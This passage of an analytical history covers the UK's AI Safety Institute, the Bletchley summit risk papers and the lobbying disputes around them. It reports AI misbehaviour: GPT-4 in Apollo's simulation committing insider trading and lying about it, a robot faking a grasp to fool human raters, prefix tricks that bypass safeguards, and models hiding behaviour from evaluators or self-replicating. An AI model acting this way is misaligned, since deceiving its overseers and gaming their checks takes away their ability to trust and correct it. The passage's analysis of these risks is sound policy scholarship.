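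Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had advised the government for seven years, partly through the AI Council, and said he was annoyed to hear that the government lacked expertise. He thought ministers were giving a great deal of attention to a small investment. He reckoned the £100 million would be spread over five years, whereas UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, spent about £7 billion a year, some of it on responsible AI.

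Lawrence also warned that a central team of specialists can bring new knowledge into an organisation quickly but has trouble spreading it to everyone else. Hogarth's rapid hiring did not solve this problem, but the government partly addressed it by having the Taskforce, and later the Institute, supply information to the unit in DSIT that monitored AI risks across government.

### A permanent institute

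Sunak announced on 26 October that he would make the Taskforce's work permanent. A week later, on the second day of the summit, DSIT published the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and the Taskforce became the Institute the same day. Hogarth stayed on as chair with the same advisory board, and the Taskforce's researchers formed the core of the new staff.

DSIT gave the Institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It was to do this in three ways:

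- It would develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems. These would cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; effects on society, such as discrimination and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators.
- It would carry out and support basic research on AI safety, partly because officials doubted that evaluations could ever reveal everything a system was able to do.
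- It would pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Companies would share information voluntarily. DSIT hoped that the Institute could act as a trusted go-between, since competition law limits what rival firms may tell each other.

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the same Lords committee, Donelan (2023) gave three reasons for the state to do this work. Companies' own safety research followed no common standard. Tests that touched on national security required secret knowledge and could expose a private tester to legal trouble. Ministers also needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. The argument about secret knowledge is the hardest to answer, because a well-funded independent laboratory could in principle solve the other two problems.

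The Institute would not be a regulator or decide the government's regulations. It also would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. DSIT defined an evaluation as an assessment that set no pass mark and no conditions for release. If the Institute found that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, it could warn the company and ministers, but the company would still decide what to do.

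The founding document also defined the Institute's purpose. The Taskforce's other two duties, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. Markson (2023) reported the split the next day in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. In just over six months, a body that the government had founded to help Britain build and use AI had shifted mainly to looking for AI's dangers.

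DSIT called the Institute permanent, but the government would continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade only if the Institute could show that it still needed that much. Even this conditional commitment was more than the Vaccine Taskforce got. Bingham recalled that the government ended its relationship with her industry experts after she left, and that officials went back to "business as usual". Ministers avoided that mistake in 2023 by keeping the research team together. The companies' promises of access were less secure, because they were made to the Taskforce and DSIT wrote only that it would seek the same access for the Institute.

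Three months later, Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that the government's effort to base the summit on evidence had led, among other things, to the decision to create a permanent body. He mentioned his team's demonstrations at the summit and a paper on AI risks that the government published shortly before it. The demonstrations cannot have prompted the decision, because Sunak announced the Institute six days before delegates saw them.

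## What did the government tell the Bletchley summit, and what did the summit agree?

On 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, the government published three papers on the dangers of advanced AI. DSIT wrote the main one, *Frontier AI*, to give delegates a common starting point. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts for a companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. A shorter companion, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looked about eighteen months ahead and drew partly on intelligence assessments.

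Officials said that neither of the first two papers was government policy. Eight outside reviewers commented on DSIT's paper without endorsing it. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who also advised the Taskforce, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI.

### What models could do, and why they might improve

DSIT began by describing what the best models could do in late 2023. They could hold long conversations, write working software, translate text, and pass many school and university exams. They also produced false statements that sounded confident, and lost track during long tasks. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps using tools such as a web browser, often got stuck in loops.

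Researchers disagreed about how much the models reasoned and how much they relied on memorised patterns. Google's PaLM model could explain jokes that nobody had told before. But language models did worse when researchers reworded a question so that it no longer resembled their training text.

DSIT warned that models might be more capable than tests suggested, because users kept discovering abilities that developers had missed. For example, asking a model to think "step by step" made it noticeably better at maths. Giving a model better tools, or training it further on a small set of good examples, could also add abilities at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

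DSIT expected rapid progress to continue for several years. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55 million-fold in a decade. Each year, better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result. The amount of training data was growing by more than 50 per cent a year.

Researchers had also found "scaling laws", which let them use the amount of computing power and data used to train a model to predict how well it would guess the next word in a text. Models that do this better tend to do better on average across many other tasks. But researchers could not use the laws to predict which abilities a larger model would gain.

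Officials were less sure about progress after 2030, when developers might run short of good data and have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on training a single model. They estimated $150 billion by tripling GPT-4's reported cost of $50 million every year for seven years, but that calculation gives about $109 billion.

They were also careful about when AI might match human abilities in general. In some surveys the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 above 10 per cent, but only about a fifth of those invited had replied. Many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years.

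### Why the risks were hard to manage

DSIT explained why developers could not simply build safe systems. Ordinary programmers write instructions for each behaviour, whereas the developer of a frontier model sets up a learning process that produces hundreds of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as instructions.

Developers therefore have to teach a model indirectly, usually by rewarding behaviour that people rate highly, and the model may learn something other than what they intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to grasp a ball by having people judge its attempts. It learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

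Users could also often get past a model's safeguards just by telling it to start its answer by agreeing to the request. Testers could not try every situation a model might meet, and DSIT called safety testing "ad-hoc", with no established standards. Researchers studying the inner workings of models had so far explained only a small part of how very small models behaved.

The risk also depends on how a company releases a model. Once a company publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy the model and cheaply remove its safeguards. A company that lets customers use the model only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but this protection has gaps. Researchers had used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an openly released model without the same safeguards. Thieves might also steal the weights, and DSIT thought companies would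 need to invest far more in security to stop the best-resourced attackers.

DSIT went further than the March white paper in criticising the industry's incentives. It compared AI companies to polluters, who suffer only part of the harm they cause and so have too little reason to prevent it. A company that spent more time on safety might also fall behind its rivals. Economists commonly use this argument to justify regulation, but DSIT proposed no rules and concluded only that the risks needed more research.

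### Harms to society

DSIT feared that cheap, realistic fakes would make people less able to tell truth from falsehood and less willing to trust accurate news. It cited a 2022 survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which 30 per cent of British adults who went online either were unsure whether information there was true or did not think about it. The survey mostly shows how people read before chatbots were common. The department acknowledged that many of these harms predated AI and called the long-term consequences highly uncertain.

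Officials cited research that found jobs in information technology, finance and law were the most exposed to AI, and those in manufacturing, farming and mining were among the least. They did not predict mass unemployment, because new kinds of work might make up for the jobs lost, as they roughly had before 1980.

The evidence on bias was firmer. Models pick up stereotypes from their training text, and removing race or sex from the data rarely solves the problem because a model can infer them from names and addresses. Developers can reduce bias, but tracing its source in a particular decision is difficult. Deciding which differences are unfair is also hard, since a doctor may have good reason to vary a dose with a patient's age.

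### Misuse

DSIT wrote that future models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Studies had shown that existing models could explain how to obtain materials, help design laboratory experiments and help find out why experiments had failed. Models connected to laboratory robots could also direct the experiments. But experts disagreed about how much this increased the danger. Much of the information was already online, and no study had yet compared people using AI with people using an ordinary web search. Anyone attempting something new in a laboratory also faced serious practical obstacles.

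The department was more confident about cyberattacks, where it thought frontier AI was likely to make existing risks significantly worse. Security researchers had used AI to create malware that kept changing to avoid detection. Criminals were already using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted. Users of hacking forums said ChatGPT had helped them recreate malware, though such boasts are weak evidence.

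DSIT judged that models gave attackers only limited help in 2023 and expected that help to increase. It did not know whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the long run. It thought defenders might fall behind in the short term, because finding and repairing weaknesses automatically might require much better models.

Its third concern was disinformation. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, people could tell the largest model's articles from human ones only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. DSIT expected personalised messages to be even more persuasive. But people could already produce disinformation cheaply, and a propagandist who has plenty of false articles may gain little from more.

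### Loss of control

DSIT described two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, people gradually hand over important decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. As evidence, it cited medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed patients and a Deloitte survey in which 43 per cent of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that it was always accurate. These examples show that people trust unreliable systems, but they fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to do without AI.

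In the second, AI systems actively gain influence at people's expense. A system would need both a tendency to do this and the ability to overcome efforts to stop it. The tendency might come from a malicious person's instructions. It might also come from a goal the developers never intended, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for many goals. Researchers had seen systems pursue unintended goals in laboratories, but had seen nothing close to an attempt to take power.

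The evidence on ability was also preliminary. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that had been set up to favour one side, and many came to agree with that side. In simple games, larger models produced more persuasive lies. Agents could do some of the tasks needed to copy themselves to other computers and stay there, but no system could complete the whole process.

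DSIT repeated throughout this part that experts disagreed. Many thought catastrophe very unlikely, and some thought talk of it distracted from present harms. The UK government called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", but still judged that it needed further research.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

The best-known statement about existential risk came from Annex A, by the Government Office for Science, rather than DSIT's discussion paper. Annex A said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misused or inadequately controlled, but added that many experts considered this "highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace the measures meant to contain it, gain control over critical systems, such as weapons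 or finance, and avoid being switched off.

The press sometimes confused these points. City AM's *No10* attributed the first statement to No 10 in its headline and presented "highly unlikely" as the view of the government's own scientists, who were in fact reporting what many outside experts thought.

It would also be a mistake to turn "highly unlikely" into a number. On the scale that government analysts used in Annex B, the phrase means a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. But in the body of Annex A, the scientists described the same expert opinion as "very low likelihood" and never said that anyone had estimated the probability at one in ten.

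Annex A described three routes to catastrophe. In the first, a system that could act and improve itself without supervision might pursue a harmful goal and resist correction. In the second, one company might get so far ahead that many essential services depended on its model, and that model might then fail. In the third, people might come to rely irreversibly on systems they did not understand. Only the first route requires an AI system to work against human control.

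The scientists distrusted confident predictions about artificial general intelligence. The experts they consulted expected it to arrive on dates ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it never would. Many of those who thought it was close had a commercial interest in AI, and the scientists warned that competition for investment was highly likely to influence what people in the industry said. The scientists also thought that whether a system counted as artificial general intelligence mattered less than what it could do, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything.

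### Five versions of 2030

Annex A ended its discussion of future developments with five scenarios, which policymakers could use to test their plans:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine existing systems into highly capable agents | Accidents, severe cyberattacks and terrorists trying to develop bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Companies automate much of the work in fields such as accounting and transport | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
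| AI "Wild West" | Many different companies and states offer moderately capable systems | More fraud and impersonation than the authorities can handle |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence | Evaluators suspect that the system hides things because it recognises their tests |
| AI disappoints | Systems still make factual mistakes and struggle with complex tasks | Investors lose interest and productivity stagnates |

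The UK government did not present these scenarios as predictions. The scientists deliberately left out any mostly favourable future and assumed governments would introduce no new measures, so that officials could consider what such measures might change. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* gives a longer account.

### How the expectations have held up

Three years later there is enough evidence to check some of what the government expected in 2023.

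*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison on biological weapons that DSIT had found missing. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. DSIT was therefore right to stress how hard practical laboratory work is.

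The trial is less reassuring about the future. Very few people in either group completed the whole set, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models may help more. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, on tests of knowledge and planning, models already do better than experts with PhDs at writing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments have failed. People with laboratory skills might gain more from that advice than novices would.

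The government correctly predicted the direction of change in cyberattacks but may have underestimated its speed. In Annex B, it judged that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, meaning a probability of 25 to 35 per cent. By that year, models had begun to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience, though completing such tasks in a test is easier than running a whole attack without human help. In July 2026, Rescorla wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that models could already mount sophisticated attacks.

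Annex B also said that open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025, and they did not. But the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a commercial model may therefore have less than a year before people can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

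The evidence in 2023 was weakest for loss of control, for which DSIT set out two conditions: models would need both the ability and a tendency to use it. Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication, one such ability, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. But the Institute had no evidence at that point of models trying to copy themselves without being prompted.

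Progress has already made one of the five scenarios, "AI disappoints", look doubtful. In that scenario, systems still struggled with multi-step tasks in 2030. By 2025 the best models succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

### What the delegates saw

The summit opened on 1 November with ten-minute demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce. They covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce chose the examples partly to persuade delegates of the risks and of the need to act together before companies released more capable systems.

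The insider trading demonstration became the best known. Apollo Research, one of the Taskforce's partners, had given GPT-4 the role of a trader at a fictional investment company. Employees told it that the firm was struggling and needed good results. They also mentioned a merger that was not yet public, and warned that trading on such information was illegal. The model acknowledged that it should not use the tip.

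After another message about the firm's difficulties, GPT-4 decided that the risk of doing nothing outweighed the risk of insider trading and bought the shares. When asked, it denied having used inside information. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* reports that the model gave this denial consistently and maintained it under direct questioning. The whole exercise was simulated, so no real money changed hands.

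The public could already use GPT-4. Nobody had told it to break the law or lie, but it did both while acting to help the company, even though it could state the rule it broke. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that can state a rule will follow it under pressure or report honestly on what it has done.

But it did not show the minister how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that his team had to search for such a case, and that he found this "a little bit soothing". The deception was repeatable within this one scenario, but Hobbhahn said the model was not plotting and called its behaviour "more of an accident".

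The demonstration also did not show that GPT-4 could escape human control. Hobbhahn thought that current models could not deceive people "in any meaningful way", but that the step to models that could was not very large. His view of future models was a forecast, which ten minutes of one model's behaviour could not confirm.

Delegates spent the rest of the first day in discussions, which the British government summarised in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They concluded that current systems did not pose an existential risk but that they could not rule one out from future systems. The Government Office for Science had written something similar a week earlier.

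### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit's main public result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed on the first day. They agreed that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of the Institute, uses this phrase to sum up what world leaders had concluded.

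The countries named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. They did not mention extinction or an existential threat. Governments that feared a pandemic or a crippling cyberattack could accept the word "catastrophic" without believing that AI could end humanity.

The declaration created no legal duties. In its chair's statement, the UK government said the countries had committed to working together on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The government also commissioned an international scientific report led by Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to hold further summits.

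China's signature was the hardest to obtain and arguably the most valuable. Some members of Sunak's party had objected to inviting China. He replied in his speech of 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who appeared at the opening session alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

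This gave Britain a text on catastrophic AI risk that both the United States and China had accepted while they were competing over the technology. But signing required little of China, which was not among the smaller group of governments that agreed with companies on the second day to work together on testing models. The British government had no access to Chinese companies' unreleased models, so it could not check them for the dangers the declaration described.

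### Complaints about the summit

Just before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that the guest list favoured large technology companies and left out people already affected by AI, such as workers who could be fired by an algorithm. They also thought the government was paying too much attention to remote dangers.

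The government's guide for participants, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused narrowly on misuse and loss of control. DSIT's discussion paper and the Taskforce's demonstrations also covered harms to society, so the evidence the government presented was broader than the agenda it had set.

The critics could also have quoted the government's own scientists, who wrote in Annex A that it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. They thought dealing with today's harms would be good preparation for some later ones, since governments would learn which measures worked.

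Matt Clifford's evidence to MPs that November answers part of the complaint. He argued that a model released in 2024 might help terrorists before any government noticed. If he was right, the danger was not remote. This was a good reason to discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks urgently, but a weaker reason to give loss of control equal prominence, because that danger depended on abilities models did not yet have.

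His argument also did not justify leaving people out. Officials replied that they had heard from hundreds of people, businesses and community organisations at earlier events, described in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. But attending one of those events did not give a trade union a say in the discussions at Bletchley, where the heads of AI companies could speak to ministers directly.

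Other observers defended the narrow agenda. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that the United Nations, the G20 and others were already working on AI's wider effects, and described Bletchley as a complement to their work. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledged the controversy over long-term risks but called the summit a substantive contribution to governing AI. The Institute for Government concluded that Sunak's gamble had succeeded.

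## Did companies and effective altruists set the agenda?

Some critics believed the summit had concentrated on remote, speculative dangers because people with ties to AI companies, or to the effective altruism movement and its funders, had turned the government's attention away from discrimination, lost jobs, surveillance and the market power of big technology firms. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many give high priority to preventing human extinction.

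Laurie Clarke made this case in a September 2023 investigation for Politico, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Shortly before the summit, the campaign group The Citizens published a list of the Taskforce advisers' connections to technology companies and effective altruist funders. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, later cited Clarke when it argued that fears about existential risk had "often eclipsed" the harm that companies' AI was already doing. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) put it more bluntly, claiming that the "weirdos have captured Westminster."

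Companies and effective altruists could have set the agenda without conspiring to do so. Officials knew little about frontier AI, so they consulted people who knew more. Many of those people had worked for the leading companies, invested in them or taken grants from a few wealthy donors who feared catastrophe. Many also knew one another. A minister who consulted five of them might mistake the shared opinion of one small community for five independent opinions. People who studied discrimination or monopoly had no comparable access to officials. The companies could accept a debate about future models because it drew attention away from the products they were already selling.

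In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Regulatory capture means that policy comes to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. The committee thought this could happen through lobbying or groupthink, or because officials without technical knowledge relied on too few private experts.

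### Ties to companies and funders

The Citizens examined four people in detail. Official records confirm their roles and some of their ties, but not the grants:

| Person | Role in 2023 | Tie reported by The Citizens | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Taskforce adviser | Worked at OpenAI until 2021, then co-founded the Alignment Research Centre (ARC), which effective altruists help to fund | Confirms that he worked for both |
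| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, whose investors include two founders of DeepMind | Confirms his stake in Entrepreneur First |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce adviser | Founded Mila, a research institute to which Google has given $10 million since 2016 | Confirms his post at Mila |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the Taskforce's research | Received $2.34 million from effective altruist funders | Confirms his role |

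Christiano's ties raise the hardest questions. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in its first progress report that he had joined its board and that it would work with ARC Evals, part of the organisation he had co-founded. Hogarth promised that appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but did not say whether Christiano would stay out of decisions about ARC. The Citizens reported that Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main grant-maker, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. He worked for OpenAI at the time and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director.

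Krueger's grants are harder to interpret. Funders who fear catastrophe naturally support researchers who already share that fear, so the grants may not have changed his mind. But funding affects how many such researchers there are and how much time they have to advise governments. Open Philanthropy has defended its grants against a similar charge from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

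The Citizens overstated other ties. It described Clifford as "deep in Google money", but the investments it listed came from Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, not from Google. It also discussed only three of the advisory board's seven members (Krueger was not on the board), leaving out the director of GCHQ, the two other national-security officials and the family doctor.

Hogarth's own account of his staff is better evidence for the critics' view. He listed people from DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as researchers from three AI safety groups. Two of those groups, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, were also working with the Taskforce as outside organisations. The next recruits were more varied and included Rumman Chowdhury, a social-harms specialist from Humane Intelligence, according to techUK (2024).

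### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had the most direct financial conflict, because he owned shares in companies whose models or safety tools the Taskforce might examine. When the UK government appointed him in June 2023, it announced that he had agreed to sell such holdings. He told the House of Lords committee in September that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares.

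The committee wanted the details made public. Munby (2023) replied in October with a summary of the process, but refused to publish the agreement she and Hogarth had signed because it was commercially sensitive. DSIT first published details in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth started.

DSIT had decided that four of his investments fell within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. By February 2025 he had sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and had arranged not to gain personally from that one. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT considered outside the Taskforce's scope. He sold the shares at their June 2023 value, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment.

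Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope and to give up any direct financial interest in them, except for small passive stakes held through collective funds. He also agreed not to share confidential information from his government work or help decide on purchases from companies in which he had an interest.

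These measures dealt with most of the financial incentive. His shares were in any case a poor explanation for his views, because the controls he had called for in his Financial Times essay could have cost Anthropic a great deal. The Lords committee found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy.

Secrecy was the bigger failure, because for more than a year the public had to take DSIT's word that it had handled the conflict of interest properly. Peers recommended that the government publicly confirm its arrangements for handling such conflicts within six months of an appointment, which in Hogarth's case would have meant by December 2023.

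### Who had access to ministers?

The dispute mixes up three questions that need different evidence: who had access to ministers, whether their advice was sound, and who gained from the policy.

The best evidence on access is a list of Sunak's meetings that the Cabinet Office supplied when he later applied to work for Microsoft. The list appears in the *Advice Letter* (2025) on that job from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which examined the jobs that former ministers and senior officials wanted to take.

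OpenAI met Sunak on 13 February 2023, three months before the three chief executives came to Downing Street. The company demonstrated a model that could handle more than text and discussed how AI might improve public services, so the first recorded contact was about AI's opportunities. Google met him two days after the chief executives did, and again in July.

The list also shows him meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April. The date is probably a mistake for 24 May, because ACOBA wrote in a separate letter that he had met Anthropic at only one such roundtable.

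Companies wanted different things from the government. Sunak met Andreessen Horowitz, a large American venture capital firm, in April 2023 and again a year later, on the same day he met OpenAI. The firm told the Lords inquiry that the government must not let big AI companies form a protected "cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". Opponents of the warnings could therefore reach the Prime Minister too, at least if they were investors.

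The Cabinet Office compiled the list for an application to Microsoft, so it covers mainly technology companies and cannot show how often Sunak met trade unions or campaigners. But those groups clearly had a smaller role in the Taskforce. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the Trades Union Congress launched its own taskforce that same week to draft a law protecting workers from misuse of AI.

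The government had a good reason to rely on insiders. Most of the leading researchers worked for private companies, where Hogarth said they could earn ten times as much. If he had refused to hire anyone with ties to an AI company or a safety charity, he would have found few people who could test a frontier model.

The security officials are important to the defence because they knew about weapons and hackers from their own work and had no obvious stake in AI companies. Hogarth told peers that the Taskforce was acting on briefings about "potentially quite consequential" increases in national-security risks, but he did not name the people who gave them. The officials on his board may have raised the alarm themselves or joined an effort that others had begun.

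The government also could need insiders and still invite others to challenge them. The Lords committee suggested that officials argue systematically against new policies, seek outside criticism and measure how policies affected competition. When peers asked a minister what DSIT was doing about capture, he proposed no new safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that, after the government formally replied to the report, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was still complaining about the lack of action.

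### Was the advice sound?

An adviser's ties are a reason to check the advice, but they cannot show that it was wrong. On cyberattacks, the advisers were right to tell ministers that the danger was growing and that Britain needed people who could measure it. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

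These results are weaker evidence that AI could escape human control, because the ability to hack into a network on request does not show that a model would try to take power.

Even sound advice about one danger could have led ministers to neglect others. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the first day of the summit. She called existential threats profound, but said AI was already causing harms that "to many people, also feel existential", and described people hurt by faulty or discriminatory systems.

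The government's record supports only part of this complaint. Sunak spent far more of his own time on catastrophic risk than on bias or workers' rights. But he did not abandon a tougher policy on those problems to do so. DSIT had already left them to existing regulators in its March white paper.

The complaint is even weaker on market power. Sunak's government passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024, which lets the competition authority impose special rules on the largest technology firms. ACOBA noted that the Act could harm Microsoft's interests.

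### Who gained from the policy?

The Citizens accused dominant companies of "pulling up the drawbridge". Strict safety rules can keep out smaller competitors, because a large company can afford lawyers and lengthy tests that would ruin a small one. But Britain introduced no such rules, and a start-up did not need a licence to train a model.

AI Now argues that companies gained because governments relied on voluntary arrangements and on the industry's own expertise, and this fits the British case better. In 2023 Sam Altman called regulation essential, but within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review certain advanced models. AI Now considered the bill a minor safety measure, but much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it hesitant support, and the governor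 vetoed it.

The fight over SB 1047 also shows that treating companies and people who fear catastrophe as a single interest group is misleading. Companies may welcome discussion of extreme risks and still resist a law meant to reduce them. Even voluntary testing had a drawback for them, since the Taskforce wanted deep access to models they had commercial reasons to guard.

AI Now went further and claimed that industry had helped set testing standards at both the British and American safety institutes. Its two examples, agreements with Scale AI and Anthropic, involved the American institute, so they are poor evidence about Britain.

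Safety researchers benefited more obviously than companies did. They got jobs, a government partner and a much larger audience for their concerns. The companies gained a respected role in making policy and avoided new legal duties, but the government had already chosen not to impose such duties before Sunak took up the warnings. If companies influenced British policy, they most likely influenced this reluctance to regulate, which the warnings did not change.

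### Later jobs at AI companies

Two people who attended the Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023 later went to work for Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, joined its external affairs team full-time in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reported that he had attended as an observer. He said he did not speak there and had no other contact with the company while in government. He got the job by answering an advertisement. The committee judged that there was a "limited" risk that people might reasonably see the job as a reward, and barred him from dealing with the British government on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left office.

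Sunak became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year. He told ACOBA that Anthropic had approached him after he stood down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay from both companies to a charity he had founded with his wife. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward, although it acknowledged that some of his policies might have benefited the company. Like Booth-Smith, he could not lobby the British government for two years after leaving office.

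The letters make a secret bargain in 2023 look unlikely, but they do not rule one out. ACOBA relied on what the applicants, their new employers and the Cabinet Office told it, and it looked mainly for decisions that favoured a particular company. A minister or adviser who hopes to work in an industry one day may avoid upsetting it without favouring any one firm or receiving any promise. But AI companies would want to hire people who had handled AI at the top of government, whatever those people had hoped for at the time.

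Clifford's move drew more criticism because he still held a public post. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds AI research with public money. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest".

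Within days he announced that he would leave ARIA, but he agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of anything improper.

There had been earlier questions about how openly the government handled Clifford's interests. When he advised Keir Starmer, DSIT left some of his AI interests out of his public register, including a role at an investment fund, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. The department said he had declared all relevant interests to it in full. As with Hogarth, officials knew about interests that the public could not see.

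In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish their assessment of Clifford's two roles. He also asked whether they would review the rules for people who move between senior policy jobs and large technology companies.

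## How can a government without legal powers test unreleased models?

British law does not oblige AI companies to show the Institute their unreleased models. The Institute relies on the companies' goodwill, and changing that would take new legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company can therefore grant pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its release) for one model and refuse it for the next.

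Both sides have reasons to keep the arrangement going. The government gets an early look at new models, and the companies get expert tests without a regulator.

### "Early or priority access"

In his speech opening London Tech Week on 12 June 2023 (*PM London Tech Week speech*), Sunak (2023) announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. His officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, but TIME reported that they had not settled the technical details. A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the access would involve.

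"Early" access presumably meant access before public release, but "priority" access could mean only being first in line afterwards. The phrase also did not specify how long the testers would have, who would choose the models or what would happen if a test found something alarming. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

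### The dispute over weights

The government first asked for the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. With the weights, researchers could have run a model on secure government computers and asked it about nuclear secrets or bioweapons without anyone outside government seeing the questions. They could also have studied its inner workings, which nobody can do by chatting with it.

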